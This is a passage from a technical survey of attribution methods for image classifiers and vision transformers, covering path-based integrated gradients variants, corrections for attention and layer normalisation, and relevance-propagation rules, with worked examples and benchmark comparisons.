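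Suppose the logit is a + 10 × (1 − a) × (b − c), where a is a pixel on the bird and b and c are in the background. All three rise from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph, and the logit also rises from 0 to 1. When the bird is fully visible (a = 1), the background has no effect on the logit. But at a fraction α of the way along the straight path, the logit's derivative with respect to b is 10 × (1 − α), which averages 5 over the path. The derivative with respect to c averages −5. Integrated gradients therefore gives a, b and c scores of 1, 5 and −5.

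Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path as it goes:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final value, pick the 10% with the smallest derivatives, ignoring signs.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, and add each derivative times the pixel's change to its score.
4. Repeat until the image is complete.

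In the example, a moves first because its derivative, 1, is smaller in magnitude than those of b and c, which are 10 and −10. When a reaches 0.9, the other two derivatives have shrunk to 1 and −1. Now b and c move, and then a finishes. The scores for a, b and c are 1, 1 and −1, so the total is unchanged but the background noise is five times smaller.

Completeness and implementation invariance still hold, because the method adds up ordinary derivatives along a path. Linearity generally fails. The scores for the sum of two networks equal the sums of their scores when the path is fixed, but here each network has its own path. Kapishnikov and colleagues give a proof that interchangeable pixels still get equal scores, while Sarpong and Commey list this property as lost. The proof seems right for the exact rule, which moves two interchangeable pixels with equal values together because their derivatives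 are equal.

The steps must run one after another, so the method is slower on a graphics processor. The path can also stray far from natural images. The user can limit this by setting anchors, which are points on the straight path that the new path must pass through. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the noise directly by using paths that run from a photograph through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel should score zero on this round trip. Over 10,000 round trips, the mean squared score was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller with Guided Integrated Gradients, depending on the network. This confirms that the method accumulates less noise, but any method that produced smaller scores would also do well on this test.

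### A path from blurred to sharp

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, trace some of the noise to the images along the path. Brightening a photograph from black gives dark pixels too little credit, and starting from random noise adds patterns not in the photograph. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, multiplying each derivative by the pixel's change at that step. The user doesn't need to choose a separate baseline image but must still choose the maximum blur.

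A result from the theory of image scales justifies the path from a blurred image to the sharp one. Under a few conditions, such as treating all positions alike, Gaussian blur is the only kind of smoothing that never strengthens a bright or dark spot. Blurring can therefore destroy features but not create them. In keeping with this, the last wrong class that the network predicted before the image became sharp was, on average, 8.59 steps from the right class in a tree of word meanings, compared with 9.17 on the path from random noise.

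The path does not depend on the network, so completeness, linearity and implementation invariance hold. Xu and colleagues drop the symmetry argument for the straight path because that argument does not account for where pixels are in the image.

The method also shows at what level of detail the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the score accumulated while the blur shrank from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most of it accumulated after the blur fell below 3 pixels, where finer details appear.

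Integrated gradients with a black baseline copies the photograph's brightness into the map. Blur Integrated Gradients copies its edges instead, because the change in a pixel at each step of blurring is the output of a standard edge-detecting filter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards shape.

In one of their examples, the network recognised a carton of eggnog. Only Blur Integrated Gradients marked the label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which suggests that it relied on the label and that the Blur Integrated Gradients map was more accurate.

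### Keeping only the part of each step along the gradient

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, leave the path alone and change how each step counts. Any step can be split into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a short step, the second part does not change the output, but multiplying it by the derivatives pixel by pixel still produces scores, which cancel in the total. IDGI, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, treats these scores as noise and removes them. If the output changes by d in a step and gᵢ is a pixel's derivative, the pixel's score grows by

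d × gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

Suppose two pixels have derivatives of 3 and −2 and both brighten by 0.1. Integrated gradients gives them +0.3 and −0.2, a total of 0.1. IDGI divides the same 0.1 in the ratio 9 to 4, which gives about +0.07 and +0.03. The second pixel gets a positive score even though brightening it lowered the output. Within a step, every score has the same sign as the change in output, so if the output rises throughout the path, the map contains no evidence against the class.

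The formula also ignores how much each pixel changed, so a black pixel can now get a nonzero score against a black baseline even though it did not change. The formula no longer multiplies the derivatives by the image, which probably explains why the IDGI maps that Singhi and Kumari examined looked patchy and did not highlight edges. In the six-pixel row, all the derivatives have the same size, so each pixel gets a sixth of 0.62, or about 0.10, and the map loses the edge along with the grain.

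IDGI loses linearity. According to Yang and colleagues, it keeps the other axioms, some only under conditions. For example, a pixel that alone changes the output is guaranteed a non-zero score only if the output rises or falls steadily along the path. Completeness holds exactly with any number of steps, because each step divides up the measured change in output, so it can no longer be used to check for too few steps. This matters because IDGI needs more steps. In Singhi and Kumari's tests on DenseNet121, going from 32 to 128 steps raised the insertion score from 0.290 to 0.374 with IDGI, but only from 0.124 to 0.127 without it.

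Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each. It improved integrated gradients and its guided and blurred versions on every network and measure. For ordinary integrated gradients on Inception V3, IDGI raised the insertion score from 0.348 to 0.478 and SIC from 0.087 to 0.294.

Singhi and Kumari repeated the insertion and SIC tests on ten networks and mostly confirmed IDGI's gains. However, IDGI slightly lowered the insertion scores of Blur Integrated Gradients on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, and the SIC of integrated gradients on ResNet152V2. Singhi and Kumari suspect that the shortcut connections in these networks caused the drops. Something else may be responsible, because Blur Integrated Gradients had unusually high insertion scores on the first three networks even before IDGI was applied. For example,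 it scored 0.430 on ResNet101V2 but 0.140 on the very similar ResNet152V2.

Neither study ran a deletion test. Muzellec and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient improved insertion scores much more than deletion scores, and the same could be true of IDGI.

### Comparing the cleaner maps

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared most of these remedies on the same images. The location scores below are the chance that a random pixel inside a human-marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so random maps would average 0.5. The photographs are from ImageNet and were used with an Inception network. The retinal scans are from a test for diabetic eye disease.

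| Method | Location, photographs | SIC, photographs | Location, retinal scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Gradient map | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.501 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.516 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.546 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | – | 0.637 |
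| XRAI | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.793 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.739 | 0.837 |

The location scores measure whether a map falls on the object, not whether the network used those pixels. SIC comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it involves the network, and the new paths gained at most 0.05 over integrated gradients on SIC.

Even these gains depend on the test. Yang and colleagues and Singhi and Kumari both used the guided and blurred versions without IDGI as points of comparison, so their results also serve as independent tests of the two paths. They computed SIC with file size and again with a measure of structural similarity to the original image. The table counts the networks on which each path beat ordinary integrated gradients:

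| Test | Guided, Yang and colleagues | Guided, Singhi and Kumari | Blur, Yang and colleagues | Blur, Singhi and Kumari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 8 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| SIC, file size | 1 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| SIC, structural similarity | 11 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Location | 3 of 11 | – | 6 of 11 | – |

The guided path did fairly consistently better on insertion and worse on SIC with file size. On SIC with structural similarity, the two studies found opposite results. Singhi and Kumari also found that the guided maps looked very different when computed on a GPU and on a CPU. Small rounding differences can change which pixels move first, and the paths may then diverge.

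The blurred path did better on SIC, which starts from a blurred image, than on insertion, which starts from a black one. This resembles the earlier finding that baselines score well when they match how the test removes pixels, though it does not explain the mixed results with structural similarity.

On the retinal scans, SmoothGrad lowered the location score of integrated gradients from 0.833 to 0.637, below that of an edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps suit these images better. Signs of disease can be as small as a dot, so smoothing that removes isolated specks from a bird photo's map can also remove evidence of disease from a retinal scan's map.

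## Why are gradients through attention and normalisation misleading?

Most of these remedies came from work on convolutional networks, where ReLUs and pooling make the derivatives jump. Vision transformers have a further problem because attention, layer normalisation and GELU (the usual activation function in ViTs) each multiply the signal by a factor that depends on the signal itself. The derivative then also includes the effect of changing that factor, which can reverse the sign of a score or cancel the total.

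### The two parts of the derivative

Take a layer with a single input x and the output f(x) = a(x) × x + b, where a(x) is the factor and b is a constant. By the product rule,

f′(x) = a(x) + a′(x) × x

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, call the first term the effective transformation, because it is what the layer did to this particular input. The second term, which they call operator variation, comes from the change in the factor. They show that all the layers of a ViT fit this form, with matrices in place of single numbers:

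| Operation | Factor | What it multiplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | Learned weights, the same for every image | The token's entries |
| Attention | Attention weights | The tokens' value vectors |
| Layer normalisation | 1 / standard deviation | The token's entries minus their mean |
| GELU | Share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x | x |

The factor of a linear layer never changes, so its operator variation is zero. A ReLU's factor is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the input leaves it there, so its operator variation is also zero except at the point where it switches. The derivative of a convolutional network with ReLUs therefore consists of the effective transformation alone. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that the input-times-gradient scores of such a network add up to the whole output if each bias also gets a score,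 equal to the bias times its derivative. The proof includes Hesse and colleagues' result for networks without biases as a special case, but it fails for a ViT.

Operator variation can also be much noisier than the factor it comes from, because taking a derivative magnifies small, rapid ripples. If a(x) = 0.5 + 0.01 × sin(100x), the factor always stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but for inputs near 1 the full derivative of a(x) × x ranges from about −0.5 to 1.5.

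### Attention to two tokens

Suppose an attention layer reads two tokens with values of 1.0 and 0.8, and each token's attention score is ten times its value. The softmax turns the scores of 10 and 8 into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 × 1.0 + 0.119 × 0.8 = 0.976.

Raising the second token has two effects. It adds to the output at the current weight, but it also draws attention away from the first token, which has the higher value. With pᵢ for a token's weight and y for the output, the derivative is pᵢ + 10pᵢ(xᵢ − y):

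| | First token | Second token | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Effective transformation | 0.881 | 0.119 | |
| Operator variation | +0.210 | −0.210 | |
| Full derivative | 1.091 | −0.091 | |
| Input-times-gradient | 1.091 | −0.073 | 1.018 |
| Value × effective transformation | 0.881 | 0.095 | 0.976 |

The full derivative makes the second token look harmful, although it added 0.095 to the output. The input-times-gradient scores also add up to 1.018, which is more than the output of 0.976. Holding the attention weights fixed gives scores of 0.881 and 0.095, which add up to the output.

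The full derivative still measures sensitivity correctly, since raising the second token from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the output by about 0.0009.

The excess of 0.042 equals the covariance between the tokens' attention scores and their values, weighted by attention. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive a similar term for full attention layers, where the covariance counts twice because the scores depend on both queries and keys. They expect this term to be non-zero in practice, since the scores depend on the tokens. Whenever it is non-zero, input-times-gradient breaks conservation, meaning that the total attribution changes from layer to layer on the way back to the input.

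### Layer normalisation cancels the total

Layer normalisation distorts the total even more. Take a token with the entries 3, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised entries are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Doubling the token to 6, 6, 2 and 2 also doubles the standard deviation, and the result is the same as before. Since the output does not respond to the token's overall size, the input-times-gradient scores add up to zero. The scores for the first normalised entry, whose value is 1, are:

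| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Input-times-gradient | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the standard deviation held fixed | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the share of the total that survives is ε / (ε + variance), which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001.

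A ViT normalises the class token just before the classifier, so the input-times-gradient scores at that point add up to almost zero, whatever the logit is. Further back, shortcuts carry part of the signal past the other normalisation layers, and biases also affect the sum. The total at the input therefore need not be zero, but it may have little to do with the logit. Ali and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies handwritten digits cut into small regions, and found that the sum of the scores tended to be lower when the output was higher.

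Integrated gradients is complete in theory, but normalisation makes the integral hard to compute. A token with entries 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 normalises to the same values as one a hundred times larger. On a path from zero, the normalised output jumps almost immediately and then stays flat, so a sum over evenly spaced steps can miss the jump. Position vectors and biases probably make the jump less extreme in a real ViT. Still, Mehri and colleagues measured an average completeness error of 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps on seven transformers, not much better than the 8.3 for input-times-gradient. They also prove that no fixed number of steps can rule out such errors.

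GELU has the same flaw in a milder form. It multiplies an input of −1 by a factor of 0.159, giving an output of −0.159. The full derivative at that input is −0.083, so input-times-gradient gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. For strongly positive or negative inputs, the factor is close to 1 or 0 and hardly changes, so the problem disappears.

### Holding the factors fixed

A simple remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Ali and colleagues do this, then compute input-times-gradient as usual. The network's prediction stays the same, and the change takes only a few lines of code because standard software has a "detach" command that uses a value without differentiating it. This takes no more computation than the ordinary method.

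They tested each change separately with insertion curves, where a larger area is better. The averages over their nine datasets are:

| What the method holds fixed | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (input-times-gradient) | 0.728 |
| Attention weights | 0.737 |
| Standard deviation in layer normalisation | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

Most of the gain came from layer normalisation. However, seven of the datasets were text and one was molecules. On the only image dataset, handwritten digits, the score barely rose, from 0.942 to 0.948.

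LibraGrad applies the same idea to large image models. It also holds GELU's factor fixed, and it works with any method that uses gradients. Mehri and colleagues tested it on seven transformers. They ran a deletion test, scored so that higher is better, and measured how well the maps matched hand-drawn object outlines. FullGrad+ in the table adds up the input-times-gradient scores from every layer, including the scores for the biases.

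| Method | Deletion | Match with outlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Integrated gradients, uncorrected | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 30.7 → 45.1 | 39.9 → 54.8 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 → 50.6 | 48.5 → 65.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 → 64.2 | 43.4 → 67.9 |

Before the correction, input-times-gradient was only slightly better than random scores. The correction did not help in every case, although Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal. On ViT-Base, input-times-gradient's score on the deletion test rose by only about one point on average across four datasets, and on medical X-rays it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. On one large model, a variant of Grad-CAM matched the outlines much less well after the correction, scoring 46.7 instead of 60.3.

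They also removed the corrections from FullGrad+ one at a time on EVA2-S, a small transformer. The deletion score was 71.7 with all corrections and 48.0 with none. It was 71.6 without the correction for the activation function, 65.2 without the one for attention and 49.9 without the one for layer normalisation. Removing the corrections for both attention and layer normalisation gave 61.2, so correcting attention but not layer normalisation was worse than correcting neither. LibraGrad also improved the maps of MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. Attention is therefore not the main reason gradient methods do badly on these models.

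### What fixed attention leaves out

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the queries and keys that produced them receive no attribution score. Suppose the class token takes in information about water in an early layer, and this makes it attend to a beak in a later one. The beak gets credit for the information it passes to the class token, but the water gets none for directing attention to the beak. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating the weights as constants makes the maps less faithful, and proposes rules that also send relevance through the softmax.

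In the two-token example, if the second token were removed, all the attention would go to the first, and the output would rise from 0.976 to 1. The second token added 0.095 to the sum, but its presence lowered the output by 0.024. Setting the first token to zero would lower the output to 0.800, because attention would move to the second token. That is a fall of 0.176, rather than the 0.881 that the first token added to the sum. Scores with fixed weights correctly divide up the layer's sum, but they can poorly predict what happens when a token is missing. The full derivative at least had the right sign for the second token.

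Completeness does not determine how much credit attention should get. Mehri and colleagues prove that when two signals are multiplied and each is complete on its own, giving them shares a and b of the credit restores completeness whenever a + b = 1. The softmax is not complete, so they give all the credit to the values. Choosing which factor to hold fixed also breaks implementation invariance. In the product x₁x₂, for example, whichever input is held fixed gets no credit and the other gets all of it.

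On ordinary ViTs, the objection seems to matter little. Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels from 3,200 ImageNet images, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two logit curves. A larger area is better. On ViT-Base, fixed attention weights scored 6.06 and their own rules scored 6.19. They recommend fixed weights for ViTs when speed is a priority. The gap was wider for the language model Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where fixed weights scored 7.85 and their rules scored 10.93, but there the two methods also treat some other layers differently.

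The same test shows that operator variation accounts for only part of the noise. Input-times-gradient scored 0.80, and holding the factors fixed raised this to 2.53. Adding a rule in the linear layers that favours inputs pushing the result in the direction it went raised the score to 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the remaining noise to shattered gradients.

### Why the patches show up in the map

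Pixel-level maps for a ViT often show a grid that matches its patches. One cause is the first layer, which applies the same weights to every patch. Suppose each patch is a row of four pixels, and the token is a single number, the weighted sum of the pixels with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. If the logit's derivative is 3 for the first token and −1 for the second, the pixel derivatives are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
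| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First patch | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Second patch | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The derivative jumps from 3 to −1 at the border, even if the photograph is smooth there. The pattern can also differ from patch to patch with 768 entries per token, as in ViT-Base.

Attention makes the blocks stand out more because it weights each token as a whole. If one patch has an attention weight of 0.10 and its neighbour 0.01, all the derivatives passing through this layer to the first patch are multiplied by a factor ten times as large.

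*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compared a ViT-B/16 with two ResNets, using maps that show which pixels of a training image influenced a prediction. The ViT's maps consistently showed patches, and the scores within a patch often looked uniform. The paper concludes that the patch size limits the map's resolution, but the first layer of ViT-Base does not strictly impose this limit. It turns each patch's 768 colour values into 768 entries, so it can preserve every detail.

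Those maps were already averages over 20 noisy copies of the image, but adding noise doesn't remove the grid because the patch borders are in the same place in every copy. Holding the factors fixed doesn't remove it either, because the patch embedding is an ordinary linear layer with no operator variation. Wróbel and colleagues' example maps still show the grid after this correction.

Other transformers can leave different patterns. Swin limits attention to small windows. In the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues saw a fine texture in Swin's gradient maps that lined up with these windows, though they did not measure it. The large square blocks in Swin's Grad-CAM maps come instead from enlarging a 7 × 7 grid to the size of the image.

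### DAVE: moving the image across the grid

DAVE holds the factors fixed and then averages over copies of the image that lie differently on the patch grid. For each of 50 copies, it does the following:

1. Mix the photograph with random noise, then rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and flip it horizontally half the time.
2. Run the network on the copy and compute the derivatives of the class logit with all the factors held fixed.
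3. Undo the flip, shift and rotation on the resulting map, so that each score returns to its original pixel.

It then averages the 50 maps and multiplies the result by the original photograph. A tenth of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch, so a pixel on the bird's beak falls near a patch border in some copies and in the middle of a patch in others. Because the grid moves relative to the bird, it averages out, while scores that follow the bird remain.

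Wróbel and colleagues used rotations of at most 20 degrees because these changed the predicted probabilities relatively little on 6,000 images. They saw no improvement beyond 50 copies. On all four ViTs they tested, DAVE put more of its positive score on the correct object than input-times-gradient did.

DAVE requires 50 forward and backward passes, and like SmoothGrad, it describes the network's average behaviour around the image. Some of the noisy copies are far from the original. At the highest noise level, the photograph is at half strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the noise is stronger than the remaining image. Some of the sharp detail in DAVE's maps may also come from the final multiplication by the photograph.

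### HiLRP: one rule for each type of operation

Many newer transformers shrink their grid of tokens in stages, as convolutional networks do, and each design has its own kinds of layers. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend fixed factors to these designs by sorting their operations into four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule for the backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map | Value vectors, merging of four patches into one | Divide the score in proportion to what each input added |
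| Product of two signals | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed and pass the score to the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Layer normalisation, softmax | Hold the denominator or gate fixed |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into heads, shifting windows | Move each score along with its value |

For example, if two inputs add 3 and 1 to an output with a score of 8, they receive scores of 6 and 2. Each rule preserves the total score, apart from small losses to biases and to constants that prevent division by zero, so any chain of these operations does too. A new model design needs a new rule only if it contains a fifth type of operation.

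The program assigns a rule to every layer, then runs the image through the network once and sends the logit back in a single backward pass. At each stage, it multiplies the values by their derivatives to get a map and compares the map's total with the logit. Before starting, it checks that every normalisation layer has its rule, because a single omission can cancel the total without an error message.

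In HiLRP's tests, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, while propagating relevance through the softmax preserved only 0.29. However, propagating through the softmax located objects better on ViT-Base, so preserving more of the total does not guarantee a more useful map.

Dividing scores strictly in proportion also gives noisy pixel maps. HiLRP therefore increases all positive weights by a quarter before dividing the scores, which makes the maps cleaner but biases them towards positive evidence. Using this rule in the first layers also changes the total score. On five networks, the pixel scores added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit, though the token scores add up to much closer to the logit.

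An earlier method without rules for these networks' special layers did worse. Its total was zero on four of the five networks and 3.08 times the logit on Swin. On those four, its highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of images, so the pointing game cannot detect this failure.

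## How do relevance methods made for transformers work?

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for earlier networks. One way to adapt it to transformers is to hold the attention weights and the standard deviations used in layer normalization fixed. Newer methods either give attention its own propagation rules or combine the attention weights of many layers into one map.

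### The epsilon and gamma rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works backward, dividing each unit's score, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Relevance is conserved if the shares from each unit always add up to that unit's own relevance.

The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added. An input with value xᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ adds zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. If zⱼ is the sum of these terms plus the bias, the rule is

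Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number with the same sign as zⱼ that prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs add 3 and 1, the bias adds 2, and the unit's relevance is 6. The inputs then get 3 and 1, and the other 2 stays with the bias. Achtibat and colleagues count this share as preserved, because a bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, but it never reaches a pixel.

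The scores become large when the inputs nearly cancel. If three inputs add 5, 1 and −4, the sum is only 2. With a relevance of 10, the epsilon rule gives them 25, 5 and −20. The gamma rule reduces this effect by multiplying the positive terms by 1 + γ before dividing:

| γ | Input adding 5 | Input adding 1 | Input adding −4 | Sum of magnitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (epsilon rule) | 25 | 5 | −20 | 50 |
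| 0.25 | 17.9 | 3.6 | −11.4 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 20 |
| Infinite | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 10 |

The signed scores add up to 10 in every row. A larger γ makes the map less noisy but understates how much some inputs lowered the result.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, write the rule so that it emphasizes positive weights. This works after a ReLU, where no input is negative. In a transformer, inputs can be negative, and multiplying a positive weight by a negative input gives a negative term, so Achtibat and colleagues use the sign of the term instead. If the unit's sum is negative, their version strengthens the negative terms.

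### When the epsilon rule equals input-times-gradient

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that LRP reduces to input-times-gradient if the network is piecewise linear, the calculation includes the biases, and ε shrinks to zero. To see why, suppose a unit's relevance equals its output times gⱼ, the derivative of the logit with respect to that output. If the unit's ReLU is on, its output is zⱼ, so its relevance is zⱼgⱼ. The epsilon rule divides by zⱼ, which cancels:

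Rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼgⱼ × xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

The last sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to xᵢ, so the input's relevance is also its value times its derivative. If the ReLU is off, both methods give zero. The argument applies at every layer back to the pixels, so the epsilon rule produces the same grainy map as input-times-gradient on a ReLU network.

Other activation functions break this equality. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule amounts to replacing the derivative of each activation function f with f(z)/z. For GELU, the methods with fixed factors hold this same ratio constant, so the epsilon rule avoids GELU's sign error. It still gives large scores when terms nearly cancel.

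### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) developed attention rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, after finding that attention in the later layers was nearly uniform. In those layers, each token mixes information from the others, so attention to a token does not show which part of the input mattered. Attention rollout uses neither the logit nor any derivatives.

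Rollout traces the mixture back to the input. Each layer adds what attention brings in to the token's old content, so Abnar and Zuidema represent the layer by the matrix

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where W holds the attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the shortcut. Rollout multiplies these matrices for all the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes this out as multiplying the weights along each path back to the input and adding up the paths.

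Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token, a bird patch and a sky patch. In the first layer, the class token attends equally to the two patches, and both patch tokens attend only to the bird. In the second layer, the class token gives the bird a weight of 0.2 and the sky 0.8. Three paths lead from the class token back to the bird patch:

| Token in the middle | Weights in A | Product |
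| --- | --- | --- |
| Class token | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Bird token | 0.1 × 1 | 0.100 |
| Sky token | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.200 |

The bird scores 0.425 and the sky 0.325, and the remaining 0.25 goes to the class token's starting vector. Using only the last layer's attention would have scored the sky four times as high as the bird, even though the sky token already contained information from the bird.

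Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence's verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model that classifies film reviews, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

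They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, including that the shortcut always carries half of the information. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the small network that follows attention. Their alternative, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow through the pipes. Its running time grows as the square of rollout's, and Chefer and colleagues found it too slow for large tests.

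The attention weights don't depend on the class being explained, so attention rollout gives identical maps for "cat" and "dog". It also treats attention that lowered the logit the same as attention that raised it.

### Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues made rollout class-specific by adding derivatives. Their 2020 method, often called Transformer Attribution, works as follows:

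1. Run LRP backward from the chosen logit to get the relevance of every attention weight.
2. Compute the derivative of the logit with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight's relevance by its derivative, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix and multiply the results for all layers, as in rollout.
5. Take the class token's row, drop the entry for the class token itself, arrange the rest as a patch grid and enlarge it.

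The LRP pass needs an extra step at shortcuts, where two signals can nearly cancel. If one signal is 100 and the other is −99, LRP splits a total relevance of 1 into scores of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores in proportion to their magnitudes, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497. The total is still 1, but the signal that subtracted 99 now has a positive score. They apply the same rescaling to matrix products, where ordinary LRP would give the full relevance to each factor.

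This conserves relevance during the LRP pass but not in the finished map, because steps 3 and 4 change the total. Achtibat and colleagues object that the result is closer to squared relevance. If an attention weight's relevance were its value times its derivative, step 3 would multiply by the derivative again. That would square the derivative, so even a weight that lowered the logit would get a positive score.

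Achtibat and colleagues also found the LRP pass numerically unstable. It sends relevance through the softmax unchanged, so an attention score of zero can receive relevance, and the next epsilon rule divides by almost zero. In an example with a language model, this way of handling the softmax produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those from their own method stayed between −4 and 4.

Combining the layers' matrices improves the map only slightly over using the last layer's alone. When Chefer and colleagues used only the last layer's matrix, the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background fell from 79.7% to 78.3%. When they used only a layer near the input, it fell to 60.3%.

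In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) dropped the LRP pass. This version, which later papers call CheferCAM, multiplies each derivative by the attention weight itself. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.3 with a derivative of +2, and another gives it 0.5 with a derivative of −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.5. CheferCAM sets the negative product to zero and then averages the two, which gives 0.3. Without setting it to zero, the average would be 0.05.

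CheferCAM needs no special rule for each type of layer, so it also works on object detectors and on models that combine images with text. The supplement to *LeGrad* compares it with Transformer Attribution on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 55.1 for Transformer Attribution and 55.7 for CheferCAM (higher is better). Removing the most relevant pixels first gave 16.4 and 16.8 (lower is better). The LRP pass in Transformer Attribution seems to add little on this model.

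### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues instead extended LRP itself, so that relevance passes through every operation back to the pixels. AttnLRP has three rules for transformers:

- **Matrix products.** Each product of an attention weight and a value first gets relevance by the epsilon rule, and then each factor gets half. The same rule divides the relevance of an attention score between queries and keys.
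- **Softmax.** If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and R′ᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score gets Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ R′ⱼ).
- **Normalisation.** The division by the standard deviation passes relevance back unchanged, which has the same effect as holding the standard deviation fixed. The other steps, such as subtracting the mean, follow the epsilon rule.

Splitting relevance equally between two multiplied factors follows from Shapley values with a zero baseline, since the product is zero if either factor is zero.

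The earlier example of two tokens, with values of 1.0 and 0.8 and attention scores of 10 and 8, shows how the first two rules work.

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight × value | 0.881 | 0.095 | 0.976 |
| Half for the value | 0.440 | 0.048 | 0.488 |
| Half for the attention weight | 0.440 | 0.048 | 0.488 |
| Attention score, after the softmax rule | 0.105 | −0.084 | 0.021 |
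| Token's total (value + attention score) | 0.545 | −0.036 | 0.509 |

The second token gets a negative score, which fits, because removing it would raise the output. But the tokens together receive only 0.509 of the original 0.976, because the softmax rule assigns the rest to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs.

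In this example, AttnLRP's scores are exactly half the input-times-gradient scores of 1.091 and −0.073. Like input-times-gradient, the softmax rule uses the derivative at the current input, so it cannot by itself remove noise that comes from this derivative. The normalisation and gamma rules have to remove it.

### Why vision transformers need the gamma rule

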